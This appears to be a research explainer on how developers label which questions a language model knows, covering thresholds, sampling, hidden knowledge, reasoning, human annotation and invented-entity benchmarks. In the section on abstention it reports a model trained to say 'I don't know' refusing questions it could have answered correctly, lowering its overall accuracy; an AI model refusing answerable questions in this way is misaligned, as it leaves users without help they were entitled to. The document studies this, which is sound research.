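# Labelling what a language model knows: hard labels, soft labels and the difficulty of verifying a predicted knowledge boundary

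## What a knowledge boundary is and why its labels are hard to check

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. Training adjusts the program's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, and the model picks up some facts about the world in the process, such as capitals, dates and the authors of books. A model's *knowledge boundary* divides the questions it can answer without outside information from those it cannot. Each model has its own boundary, and it is often impossible to tell from an answer's wording which side a question is on, because models can be just as fluent when they are wrong.

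To locate a model's knowledge boundary, developers label questions as known or unknown to the model, then use the labels to train and test other systems. Nobody can directly inspect what a model knows, so the labels are estimates, and their accuracy is hard to check.

### Answering with and without documents

Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, tested what a model has stored by giving it a question and nothing else, which they called "closed-book question answering". They further trained versions of Google's T5 model on questions and answers alone, and the best version scored 61.6% on the official test of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. They conceded that the model spreads its knowledge over its parameters in an inexplicable way, and that it produces realistic-looking answers when it is unsure.

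The open-book alternative is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system fetches documents and gives them to the model along with the question. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measured what documents add for nanochat, a family of small models whose training data anyone can inspect. One version with 1.9 billion parameters answered 20% of a set of Google search queries correctly closed-book, and 47% when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. But retrieval takes time and lengthens the input, and irrelevant documents lowered nanochat's accuracy.

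To decide whether an answer is right, researchers compare it with a *reference answer*, the answer that the dataset lists as correct. Reference answers have gaps, so this comparison can mark correct answers wrong. When Roberts and his co-authors read 150 replies that the automatic comparison had marked wrong, they found 20 that differed from the reference only in phrasing and another 20 that were right but missing from the list of accepted answers. For a question about where the US launches space shuttles from, the dataset listed "florida", so the model's answer, a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, was marked wrong.

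### One question, thirty answers

A model can give different answers to the same question. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the user decides how to pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Temperature sampling raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and then draws a token at random from them. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. With the same parameters throughout, it produces the first name 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 0.36 and 0.16 before rescaling, so the first name's share rises to 69%. That share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

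The running example is the question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Toledo is in Belize, and the reference answer is Punta Gorda. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put this question to Google's PaLM 2-S, which sometimes answered Punta Gorda and sometimes Belmopan, the national capital. The example uses an invented count of 20 correct answers out of 30 sampled.

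The estimated success rate is then 20/30, or 0.67. A *hard label* uses a threshold to sort the question into a category, so whether the model "knows" the capital of Toledo District depends on the threshold. The same 30 answers make the question unknown at a threshold of 0.9 and known at 0.5. Some published rules would call it "weak" rather than known or unknown. A *soft label* keeps the number itself, 0.67, and leaves the decision for later.

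### What people do with the labels

Sampling takes a lot of computation at scale. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) labelled 791,060 facts in Arabic and English for five models, with eight samples per question, and its experiments took about 9,950 hours of graphics-processor time. This is why researchers are interested in *boundary predictors*, which guess whether a question lies inside the boundary, usually before the model has generated any answer. Aijaz and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations at the end of the question. When the probe was given one known question and one that the model had never answered correctly, it scored the known one higher 89% to 95% of the time, depending on the model.

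A system can use labels and predictors to decide when to retrieve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, trained a predictor for models that take images as well as text, and ran searches only for the questions it placed outside the boundary. In the running example, a threshold of 0.9 sends the question about Toledo District to the search engine. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers without searching, and it will be wrong one time in three if the 30 samples are representative. The better threshold depends on how much time or money a search takes and how much harm a wrong answer does, neither of which is a property of the model.

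Labels also help to teach a model *abstention*, or declining to answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model, and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". After training, the model was right on 61.8% of the test questions it chose to answer, compared with 43.0% for a model trained on the original answers. But the abstaining model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of all questions right, down from 43%. Some of its refusals were apparently on questions it could have got right. Labels also affect how refusals are graded. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal as truthful when the model's measured accuracy on the question is below a threshold. By that rule, "I don't know" is an honest reply about Toledo District if the threshold is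 0.9, but a failure if it is 0.5.

The remaining use is measuring self-knowledge. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) adopts a working definition from psychology, in which self-knowledge is the statistical match between how well a subject performs and what the subject reports. *AwarenessBench* (2026) tests for this by asking the model separately for an answer and for a yes-or-no judgement on whether it has the knowledge to answer. It counts the judgement as accurate if a "yes" goes with a correct answer or a "no" with a failure. Neither judgement describes a model that answers a question correctly only some of the time. For example, a model with a success rate of 0.67 on Toledo District would score 0.67 on average by always saying "yes" and 0.33 by always saying "no".

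### The fact, the store, the behaviour and the report

Discussions of what a model knows often fail to distinguish between the fact itself, the information stored in the model, the model's behaviour under one procedure, and its report about itself.

Punta Gorda is the capital of Toledo District in Belize. This would be true even if no model had ever encountered it. The reference answer is someone's record of that fact.

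Stored information is whatever training has left in the parameters. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a parametric boundary, around everything that at least one phrasing could draw out of the model, from an outward boundary, around what testers can confirm with the limited phrasings they try. The two can differ widely. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a classifier on the models' internal activations to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A count of 0 in 30 for Toledo District would therefore not prove that the name is missing from the parameters.

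Researchers disagree about how often this happens, partly because they define "stored" and "known" differently. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when the prompt repeated the Wikipedia text leading up to it. By that test GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, yet without a reasoning step they failed to recall 25–33% when asked in other ways. Aijaz and colleagues argue the opposite for the obscure facts they took from Arabic Wikipedia. Of the facts they labelled unknown, 91–98% never appeared in any of eight samples, which they take as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge. Eight samples are weak evidence of that, given the result with 1,000 samples. Aijaz and colleagues also argue that the distinction between missing and unrecalled knowledge makes no practical difference if the model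 never produces the answer, which is a fair point for someone deciding whether to run a search.

A tester has to judge what a model knows from its behaviour under a particular procedure, which includes the prompt, temperature, number of samples and grader. Changing the procedure changes the labels. When Aijaz and colleagues tested Gemma-4-12B on Arabic questions, 9.0% were labelled known with a reasoning step before the answer and 6.5% without it. Smaller interventions have smaller effects. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling one model to think step by step raised its closed-book recall by a little over one percentage point on each of two datasets.

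A model's reports about itself are a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave replies like "I don't know" to 51.5% of the Arabic questions that Aijaz and colleagues had labelled unknown, but to only 5.0% of the English ones, so its readiness to admit ignorance evidently depends a good deal on the language of the question. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own measured behaviour on nine evaluations, most of them about conduct, such as giving in to pressure, and one about capability. On the capability evaluation, the predictions hardly correlated with performance (0.06) when the model had only a description of the task. Showing it the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.43, but asking the same thing about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.40. This suggests that the models could partly predict which questions are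 hard for AI systems, but not much about which are hard for themselves in particular.

### Why nobody can simply check

A boundary predictor predicts what a language model knows, and its developers score the prediction against labels drawn from the model's behaviour under one procedure. There is no independent record of the model's knowledge against which to check either the prediction or the label. In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues called assessing a model's knowledge an open problem because there is no ground truth about what the model truly knows. Chen and colleagues likewise name the difficulty of verifying predicted boundaries as one of two reasons why the task is hard.

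Suppose a predictor outputs "unknown" for Toledo District. This prediction is right if the labels were made at a threshold of 0.9 but wrong if they were made at 0.5, even though the model is the same. A high score shows that a predictor reproduces the labels. If the labels are systematically wrong, for example because the grader rejects correct spellings, a predictor that learns the error scores better than one that does not.

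Repeating the measurement reveals only part of this problem. Aijaz and colleagues drew fresh samples for 5,004 facts and found that 98.9% of the unknown labels and 93.3% of the known ones stayed the same, but only 59.6% of those in their middle category, which would include a question with a success rate of 0.67. Stable labels are better than unstable ones, but a faulty grader also produces stable labels. Benchmarks that use questions chosen to be beyond the model's knowledge, such as questions about invented people, have this problem too. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) write in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* that their "unknown" label records eligibility under the benchmark's rules and is not a direct observation of the model's internal knowledge.

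A model's training data, when public, is the closest thing to an outside record of what the model knows. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) searched the training data of Pythia, an open model, for documents that answer TriviaQA questions. It also examined a behavioural rule that treats a question as unanswerable unless the model gets it right every time. Questions that failed this rule were about as likely as any others to have an answer in the data. The share was 94.7%, the same as in the whole test set, where 10,672 questions have an answer in the data and 594 do not. This may be because Pythia, a fairly weak model, fails so strict a rule on almost every question.

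A model does not retain everything it was trained on. The nanochat version that got 20% of the search queries right had the answers to those queries in its training data, so it missed four out of five answers it could have learned. On queries for which Gu and colleagues found no answer in the data, it got 0.8% right. An answer's absence from the training data is therefore good evidence that a model cannot give it, but finding the answer there does little to show that the model can. Even if a page about Punta Gorda turned up in the training data of the model in the example, that would not explain its ten wrong answers.

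## Deciding what counts as knowing an answer

To label a question as known to a model, one must first decide what counts as knowing the answer, and there is no standard definition. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took definitions of knowledge from epistemology and adapted them to language models. They also asked 100 philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether language models really know anything. *Beyond Questions* (2026) still found no consensus and settled for judging a model's knowledge by its output. Most work on knowledge boundaries does the same, and the choice of which outputs count can move the boundary by tens of percentage points.

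### Every phrasing, some phrasings or none

*Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts facts by how reliably a model answers correctly when the question is reworded. A wording succeeds if the model's probability of giving the correct answer exceeds a set threshold, which is above 0.5 and no higher than 1. A fact is *prompt-agnostic knowledge* if every wording succeeds, *prompt-sensitive* if only some do, and *unanswerable* if none does. The knowledge boundary includes the first two classes, so one successful wording is enough for a fact to count as known.

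Suppose the model in the running example answers "What is the capital of Toledo District?" correctly 67% of the time, "Which town is the capital of Toledo District?" 90% of the time, and "Where is Toledo District governed from?" 40% of the time. The fact is prompt-sensitive at a threshold of 0.6 or 0.8, and unanswerable at 0.95. A labeller who needs a plain known or unknown gets these results:

| Rule | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 |
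|---|---|---|
| The first wording must pass | known | unknown |
| At least one wording must pass | known | known |
| Every wording must pass | unknown | unknown |

The formal definition uses the probability of a single answer. If the model writes "Punta Gorda" 45% of the time and "Punta Gorda Town" 35%, neither exceeds 50%, although the model is right 80% of the time. A labeller therefore needs to add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers.

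The rules give very different totals on real data. Yin et al. tested the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on PARAREL, a set of facts with several phrasings each. The model got 34% right with one randomly chosen phrasing and 55% when success on any paraphrase counted. The figure rose to 71% when an algorithm adjusted the prompt step by step to make the correct answer more probable, with a penalty for drifting from the original meaning. Such a search could insert the answer into the prompt, so they also ran it on false facts. It produced 3.4% of the false answers in one dataset, about the same as the ordinary paraphrases did (3.3%). The choice of rule can also change which model scores higher. On a second set of true facts, Vicuna beat LLaMA2 by 51% to 50% when any paraphrase counted, but lost by 12 points when the algorithm chose the prompt.

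Calderon and colleagues, however, compared two styles of phrasing across 13 newer models and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. This doesn't contradict the LLaMA2 result, because they compared overall distributions of scores, and a model can score the same on two phrasings while failing different questions. A rule that accepts success on any paraphrase counts every question the model gets right under either phrasing.

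The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* places the parametric and outward boundaries, introduced earlier, inside a *universal boundary*, which contains everything that humans know and can express as a question and answer. A fact is inside the parametric boundary if the model succeeds on at least one wording of the question, but inside the outward boundary only if it succeeds on every wording that testers try. At a threshold of 0.6, the capital of Toledo District is inside the parametric boundary but not the outward one.

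The outward boundary can only approximate the parametric one, because testers try a handful of the practically unlimited ways to word a fact. A model that fails on three wordings might succeed on a fourth. Another wording can also overturn a success. Toledo District would have passed at 0.6 with only the first two wordings, but the third excluded it. Adding wordings can shrink the outward boundary but never enlarge it.

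### Wrong answers that are not ignorance

A model can fail to start a correct answer that it could have finished. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors.

The correct first token is also a hint, since someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok et al. therefore compared it with a wrong token that suited the same type of answer and to which the model had assigned about the same probability. Four models changed their answers about equally often with either token, but they continued the correct one more confidently in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence of some stored knowledge, but the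 margin is modest, and some of the corrected errors were probably just better guesses. The gains were smaller in Arabic and Russian, where the first token is often a single letter.

Refusals are harder to interpret. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that the choice between refusing and making something up happens inside the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world, and the model need not represent whether its answer is correct. Refusal rates also vary widely between models and languages. On questions that Aijaz and colleagues labelled unknown, Qwen3.6-35B gave replies like "I don't know" 70.1% of the time in Arabic and 21.4% in English, while Gemma-4-12B did so 5.5% of the time in Arabic and 0.1% in English.

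How a labeller counts refusals can change the label. Suppose 20 of the 30 answers about Toledo District were correct, 4 were wrong and 6 were refusals. If refusals count as failures, the success rate is 20/30, or 0.67. Calderon and his co-authors leave out unattempted answers, which would give 20/24, or 0.83. With a threshold of 0.75, the first method labels the question unknown and the second labels it known. Aijaz and his co-authors are stricter and never credit a hedged answer, even if it contains the right name. In their audit, this rule affected at most 0.21% of the unknown labels.

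Some answers are marked wrong only because of their format. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 TriviaQA questions that a model got right before further training and wrong after it, judged by exact match with the reference answer. Format or wordiness caused 77.3% of these errors, and a prompt with four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers. A model may also get an answer wrong because it doesn't reason well enough to recall it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* found that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training improves it.

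### Right answers that are not knowledge

A multiple-choice test might offer Punta Gorda, Belmopan, Belize City and Dangriga as the capital of Toledo District. A blind guess will be right a quarter of the time. A model that knows the answers to 40 out of 100 such questions and guesses the other 60 will get 40 + 15 = 55 right on average, so more than a quarter of its correct answers are luck. Subtracting 0.25 from its accuracy and dividing by 0.75 recovers the share it knows, (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. This correction assumes that every guess is blind, but a model that can rule out two of the wrong towns will guess right half the time.

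Repeated attempts at a single question expose guessing only if the model must answer correctly most of the time. A model that guesses blindly and independently among four options eight times has a 90% chance of being right at least once, but only a 0.4% chance of being right six or more times. But a model's guesses are rarely independent. If the options stay in a fixed order, a model that always picks option A will score eight out of eight on about one question in four. Calderon and his co-authors shuffled the options so that each position held the correct answer exactly twice in eight attempts, so a model that always picks option A would score only two. Shuffling does not detect guessing by a model that always picks the most familiar name and happens to be right.

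True-or-false questions are worse, because a model can get them right by answering "yes" regardless of what they say. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered "yes" every time and scored exactly 50%, since half of the conclusions did follow. Yin and his co-authors showed LLaMA2 statements in several phrasings and counted a statement as known if the model accepted any phrasing. By this test, LLaMA2 knew 44% of the true statements in PARAREL, but also 36% of the false statements in another dataset.

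Open questions are harder to guess, but they can contain cues to the answer. *Inside-Out*, by Gekhman and colleagues, includes a question about which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "Volvo" counts as correct, and a model could copy it from the question. Aijaz and his co-authors never give credit when the reference answer appears in the question, a rule that applied to 4,070 of their Arabic questions.

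### Facts that models hold but rarely state

The Volvo question also illustrates a definition of knowledge that doesn't depend on any single reply. *Inside-Out* collects many candidate answers to a question, pairs each correct candidate with each wrong one, and computes the fraction of pairs in which the correct one scores higher. The model fully knows the answer if the fraction is 1. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities, which measure its external knowledge, or from a probe on its internal activations, which measures its internal knowledge. If the internal figure is clearly higher than any external one, the difference is *hidden knowledge*.

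For the Volvo question, the candidates from Gemma-2-9B included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and "Volvo" only 0.012. By these probabilities, the correct answer scored higher in three of the eight pairs. When the experimenters showed the model each candidate and measured the probability that the model would call it true, the correct answer scored higher in five. With the probe, it scored higher in all eight.

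The full experiment covered three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, because these are hard to guess. The probe beat every external score for every model and type of question. Its average relative advantage was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The share of questions where the probe still ranked the correct answer first falls from the 9% given earlier to 7.2% if the model's own probability for the answer must also be below 1%.

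Some researchers doubt that findings like this require hidden knowledge. In the logic test that produced 1,200 "yes" answers, a probe scored a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" did almost as well, at 89%. The "yes" score was too high throughout, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. So most of the information that seemed hidden was already in the output scores.

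This objection has less force against *Inside-Out*, which uses only the order of the candidates, because the order doesn't change if all the scores shift together. A bigger problem is that Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models wrote free answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. *Inside-Out* trained its probe to distinguish correct answers produced by greedy decoding from wrong answers sampled at high temperature, so the probe may have learned some difference in style. Servedio et al. (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, could only partly confirm earlier claims that internal activations encode truthfulness, and had trouble extending them to text written by language models. By contrast, *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that simple models trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often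 estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answer did. Some hidden knowledge very likely exists, but it is hard to say how much.

Calderon and his co-authors avoid the problem by using behaviour alone. To test whether a model has stored a fact, they show it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and give it two tasks. The fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on at least one of them. The model *knows* the fact only if it passes the same mark on all four of a set of questions asked without that text, two of which run in reverse, as in "Which district has Punta Gorda as its capital?" Because storage requires one success and knowledge requires four, some of the gap between them comes from the definitions, but not all of it. Gemini-3-Pro had stored nearly as large a share of the facts from the least-visited pages (94.5%) as from the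 most-visited (99.5%). Without reasoning, though, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 84.6% of those from the most-visited.

Missing facts are a bigger problem for small models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that were neither stored nor known fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

### Answering after a reasoning step

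Many current models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged. It used two sets of 1,000 questions, sampled up to 100 answers per question, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

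Pass@k is a lenient measure because it counts lucky guesses. A model that guesses correctly 2% of the time has a pass@100 of 87%. One of the paper's examples asks for the year in which the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. A hundred guesses at recent years would probably include 2018 as well. Pass@100 is therefore better suited to estimating the parametric boundary than to predicting whether the model will answer a user's next question correctly.

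Accuracy on a single attempt rose too, even though most of the questions need only one fact and no working out. Extra computation explains part of the rise. When the experimenters replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The content of the reasoning also helps, because related facts can lead to the answer. The model gave the wrong answer for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but the right one when the prompt listed the first nine. Meaningless text of the same length didn't help with this question.

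The model generates the related facts itself, and they may be false. On one set, 41.4% of the reasoning chains whose facts were all correct led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained between chains for the same question.

### Missing facts or failed recall

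Two results from Aijaz and his co-authors suggest that most of the facts they labelled unknown are missing from the models. Between 91% and 98% of these facts never appeared in eight samples, and reasoning raised Gemma-4-12B's known share in Arabic only from 6.5% to 9.0%. These results conflict less than they seem to with the work on hidden knowledge and recall.

The first figure, 91–98%, is weaker evidence than it seems. Aijaz and his co-authors count a question as unknown if fewer than 25% of its answers are correct, which with eight samples means none or one. The figure therefore only separates questions with no correct answers from questions with one. They also cite their probe, which can distinguish unknown facts from known ones. But a probe trained on whether answers are correct would detect failed recall as readily as missing facts.

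As for reasoning, the two groups measured similar effects in relative terms. This is how often a single answer was correct:

| Model and questions | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 27.9% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 56.9% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-12B, Arabic questions | 8.5% | 11.9% | 40% |
| Gemma-4-12B, English questions | 12.0% | 15.0% | 25% |

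Gemma's gains are small in percentage points because its starting score was so low. The numbers fit both one group's account of an expanding boundary and the other's account of wasted computation.

There is still good reason to think that many of the Arabic facts are missing. In models trained to reason, Calderon and his co-authors found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known, and only 5–20% of those that weren't stored. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the known share rose by 2.5 points out of a possible 93.5, a net recovery of under 3%. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the result looks much more like missing facts than failed recall. Aijaz and his co-authors tested open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters on Arab culture, while the 95–98% storage figures come from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 on general Wikipedia facts. A small model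 can lack facts that a large one has stored but can't easily recall. Settling the question would require showing the models the Wikipedia text that leads up to each Arabic fact and checking whether they can complete it.

### What a label should state

Since all these choices affect the result, a "known" label means little without a record of how the labeller assigned it. The record should name the exact model version, because companies change or withdraw their models without notice, as *Beyond Questions* warns. It should also include the full prompt, with any worked examples, and state the language used. When Sok and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-70B on a multilingual set of questions, it answered 52.4% correctly in English and 28.4% in Arabic.

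The reasoning mode should also be included, along with the effort setting and the length limit. When Aijaz and his co-authors raised the effort setting of gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its reasoning became about 20 times longer and its known share in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. But at high effort, almost half the samples reached the 8,000-token limit before the reasoning had finished. If a labeller counted those samples as wrong answers, the known share would depend on the token limit as well as on what the model knows.

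The record also includes the sampling settings, which are the temperature, the number of samples, the threshold and the treatment of refusals. For the running example, it might show that a given version of the model was asked "What is the capital of Toledo District?" in English, with no worked examples and reasoning off, and answered correctly in 20 of 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7. With refusals counted as wrong, the question would be labelled as known at a threshold of 0.6.

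## Human labels, and questions whose status is fixed in advance

The record for Toledo District is based on 30 graded answers, and the most direct way to grade them is to ask people. People can also label a question without looking at any answers, which takes much less work. Some researchers avoid such judgements by asking about things whose status they control, such as animals that don't exist. Labels made in either of these ways can be very reliable, but they give more information about the question than about the model.

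### What annotators can judge

Annotators may grade a model's answers, judge whether a question has a definite answer at all, or judge whether retrieval would help. For the running example, the results would look like this:

| Task | What the annotator needs | Result for Toledo District |
|---|---|---|
| Grade the answers | The question, the reference answer and all 30 replies | 20 right, 10 wrong |
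| Judge answerability | The question | Answerable |
| Judge whether retrieval would help | The question and some idea of what a search finds | Probably yes |

Only the grades depend on the model. A second model that always replied "Punta Gorda" would get 30 out of 30, while the other two labels would stay the same. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) distinguishes question-side information, such as the topic and format, from model-side information, such as whether a particular model has the necessary knowledge. An annotator who sees only the question has no model-side information and can at best guess what language models usually know.

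To get a reference point for their sampling-based labels, Chen and colleagues asked annotators whether retrieval could help answer each of a set of questions about images. They don't give the size of this human-labelled set, but it was too small to hold any of it back for validation. Predictors built on Qwen-VL and DeepSeek-VL both reached a training accuracy of 96.25%, which shows only that they could reproduce the labels they were trained on.

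The two models probably shared one set of labels. The paper describes only one set, doesn't mention showing the annotators any model's answers, and reports the same accuracy for both predictors to two decimal places. But the models differ in what they can answer. On 9,009 questions from OK-VQA, which require general knowledge beyond the picture, DeepSeek-VL's sampled answers averaged 4.92 on a scale from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct), while Qwen-VL's averaged 3.70. When only one model needs help with a question, a shared label is wrong for one of them. Despite the apparently shared labels, the two predictors sent 38% and 75% of the same mixed test questions to the search engine.

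### The cost of grading every answer

Chen and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of about 340,000 questions, or 10.2 million answers per model. At ten seconds each, grading them would take one person about 28,000 hours, which is 16 years of full-time work. Grading a second model's answers would double that. Judging each question once, without any answers, would take about 940 hours.

Grading identical answers together would cut the total to about 2,800 hours if the 30 answers to each question included only three different ones, but long answers rarely repeat word for word. The grades also apply to only one version of one model. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) found in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* that training a model on labels made from another model's answers lowered its share of truthful replies, so a new model needs new labels.

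In *KBM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) criticise earlier work of this kind as labour-intensive and heavily reliant on manual labels, which can create biases. They don't give an example, but a grader from Belize might accept "PG", a local name for Punta Gorda, while a grader from elsewhere marks it wrong. Zhang and colleagues also reject the less laborious alternative of judging the question alone, because it cannot determine whether a particular model has mastered the fact.

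Questions with many correct answers are harder still to label. In *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, Wen, Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 for lists, such as animals unique to Australia. It gave an average of 52 answers to each of 953 questions. They focused on the last quarter of each list, where they expected more mistakes, but this left about 12,000 answers to check. They considered expert annotation too expensive and used a model with web access instead. A single label per question doesn't suit these lists, because GPT-4 can be right about the red kangaroo and wrong about the echidna, which also lives in New Guinea.

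Human grading is practical for a sample. Grading 30 answers to each of 400 questions would take about 33 hours, and 400 questions are enough to estimate the share of known questions to within about five percentage points. Researchers often have people grade a sample to audit automatic graders.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions have no definite answer, so no model can know the answer. Yin, Sun and colleagues collected 2,858 candidate questions of this kind from websites such as Quora for the SelfAware dataset, described in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently. The researchers kept the 1,032 that all three called unanswerable. In a sample of 100, 27 were matters of personal preference, 25 lacked a scientific consensus (such as whether we are alone in the universe) and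 23 were philosophical. The rest asked for speculation about the future or left too many variables unspecified.

Unanimous agreement makes these labels fairly dependable, but some are debatable. In one published example, John earns 6 dollars mowing lawns and 18 dollars weeding, and the question is how long the money would last if he spent 3 or 5 dollars a week. "Eight weeks or just under five" seems a good answer.

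SelfAware's 2,337 answerable questions are a bigger problem. They come from existing datasets, and labelling them answerable assumes that models know the answers because Wikipedia contains them. GPT-4, tested on a random sample, answered only 42.64% of the answerable questions correctly. If a model with that accuracy said "I don't know" to every question it couldn't answer correctly, and only to those, it would flag all 1,032 unanswerable questions and about 1,340 answerable ones.

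SelfAware uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are labelled unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model flags. A model with perfect knowledge of its own boundary that flagged 2,372 questions, including all 1,032 labelled unanswerable, would have a precision of 1,032/2,372, or 0.44, and a recall of 1. Its F1 score would be 2 × 0.44 × 1 / (0.44 + 1), or 0.61, which is lower than GPT-4's 0.75. Two volunteers, who had half an hour for 100 questions, averaged 0.85. Their score measures agreement with the analysts, although SelfAware calls it "human self-knowledge".

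*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its labels in advance. It uses 100 unknowable questions, on topics such as fictional diseases and future events, and 100 knowable questions with verifiable answers. The "unknowable" label is correct for any model, but the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, may not have learned the answers to all the questions labelled "knowable".

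Developers also use such labels in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, assigns "I don't know" to questions that depend on a particular source or an unstated date, such as the calories in a product. Questions that public information can reliably answer keep their reference answers. By this rule, the label for the question about Toledo District is "Punta Gorda", even for a model that has never produced that name.

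Recognising an unanswerable question and recalling a fact are different skills, and one can improve while the other gets worse. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) combines 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. In its tests, fine-tuning models for reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average, although reasoning often improves closed-book recall, as described earlier.

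Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, object that tests like these impose a human idea of what is feasible. They asked five models to write some tasks they could do and some they couldn't, then gave each model 800 of its own tasks to attempt. The models' later verdicts matched the original ones at most 80% of the time. This method removes the human labels, but it still counts a model as consistent if it wrongly calls the same task impossible both times.

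### Invented entities

If an entity doesn't exist, there are no facts about it for a model to know. Yin, Huang and Wan (2023), in *ALCUNA*, invented 3,554 organisms and generated 84,351 questions about them. Each organism inherits some properties from a real parent species, while others come from its relatives or have altered values. Its name combines pieces of real names, as "alcuna" combines "alpaca" and "vicuña". The same method could turn Corozal and Toledo, two districts of Belize, into "Corledo District", whose capital no model knows.

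A model can still get some of these questions right. The alcuna has the alpaca's diet, so a model that takes the name as a hint could guess what it eats. For altered numbers, the program adds random noise scaled to a tenth of the original value, so a body mass of 60 kg will usually stay between 48 and 72 kg. Correct guesses matter little in the original test, which supplies the new facts in the prompt and measures how well models use them, but they matter more when the questions are treated as guaranteed unknowns.

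Cheng and colleagues used 8,857 of the questions in this way. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to say "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer, and later fine-tuned it on labels made from its own answers to TriviaQA. The table shows the share of unknown questions that it refused:

| Questions | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented organisms (ALCUNA) | 92% | 98% |
| TriviaQA | 54% | 84% |
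| Google searches (Natural Questions) | 55% | 72% |

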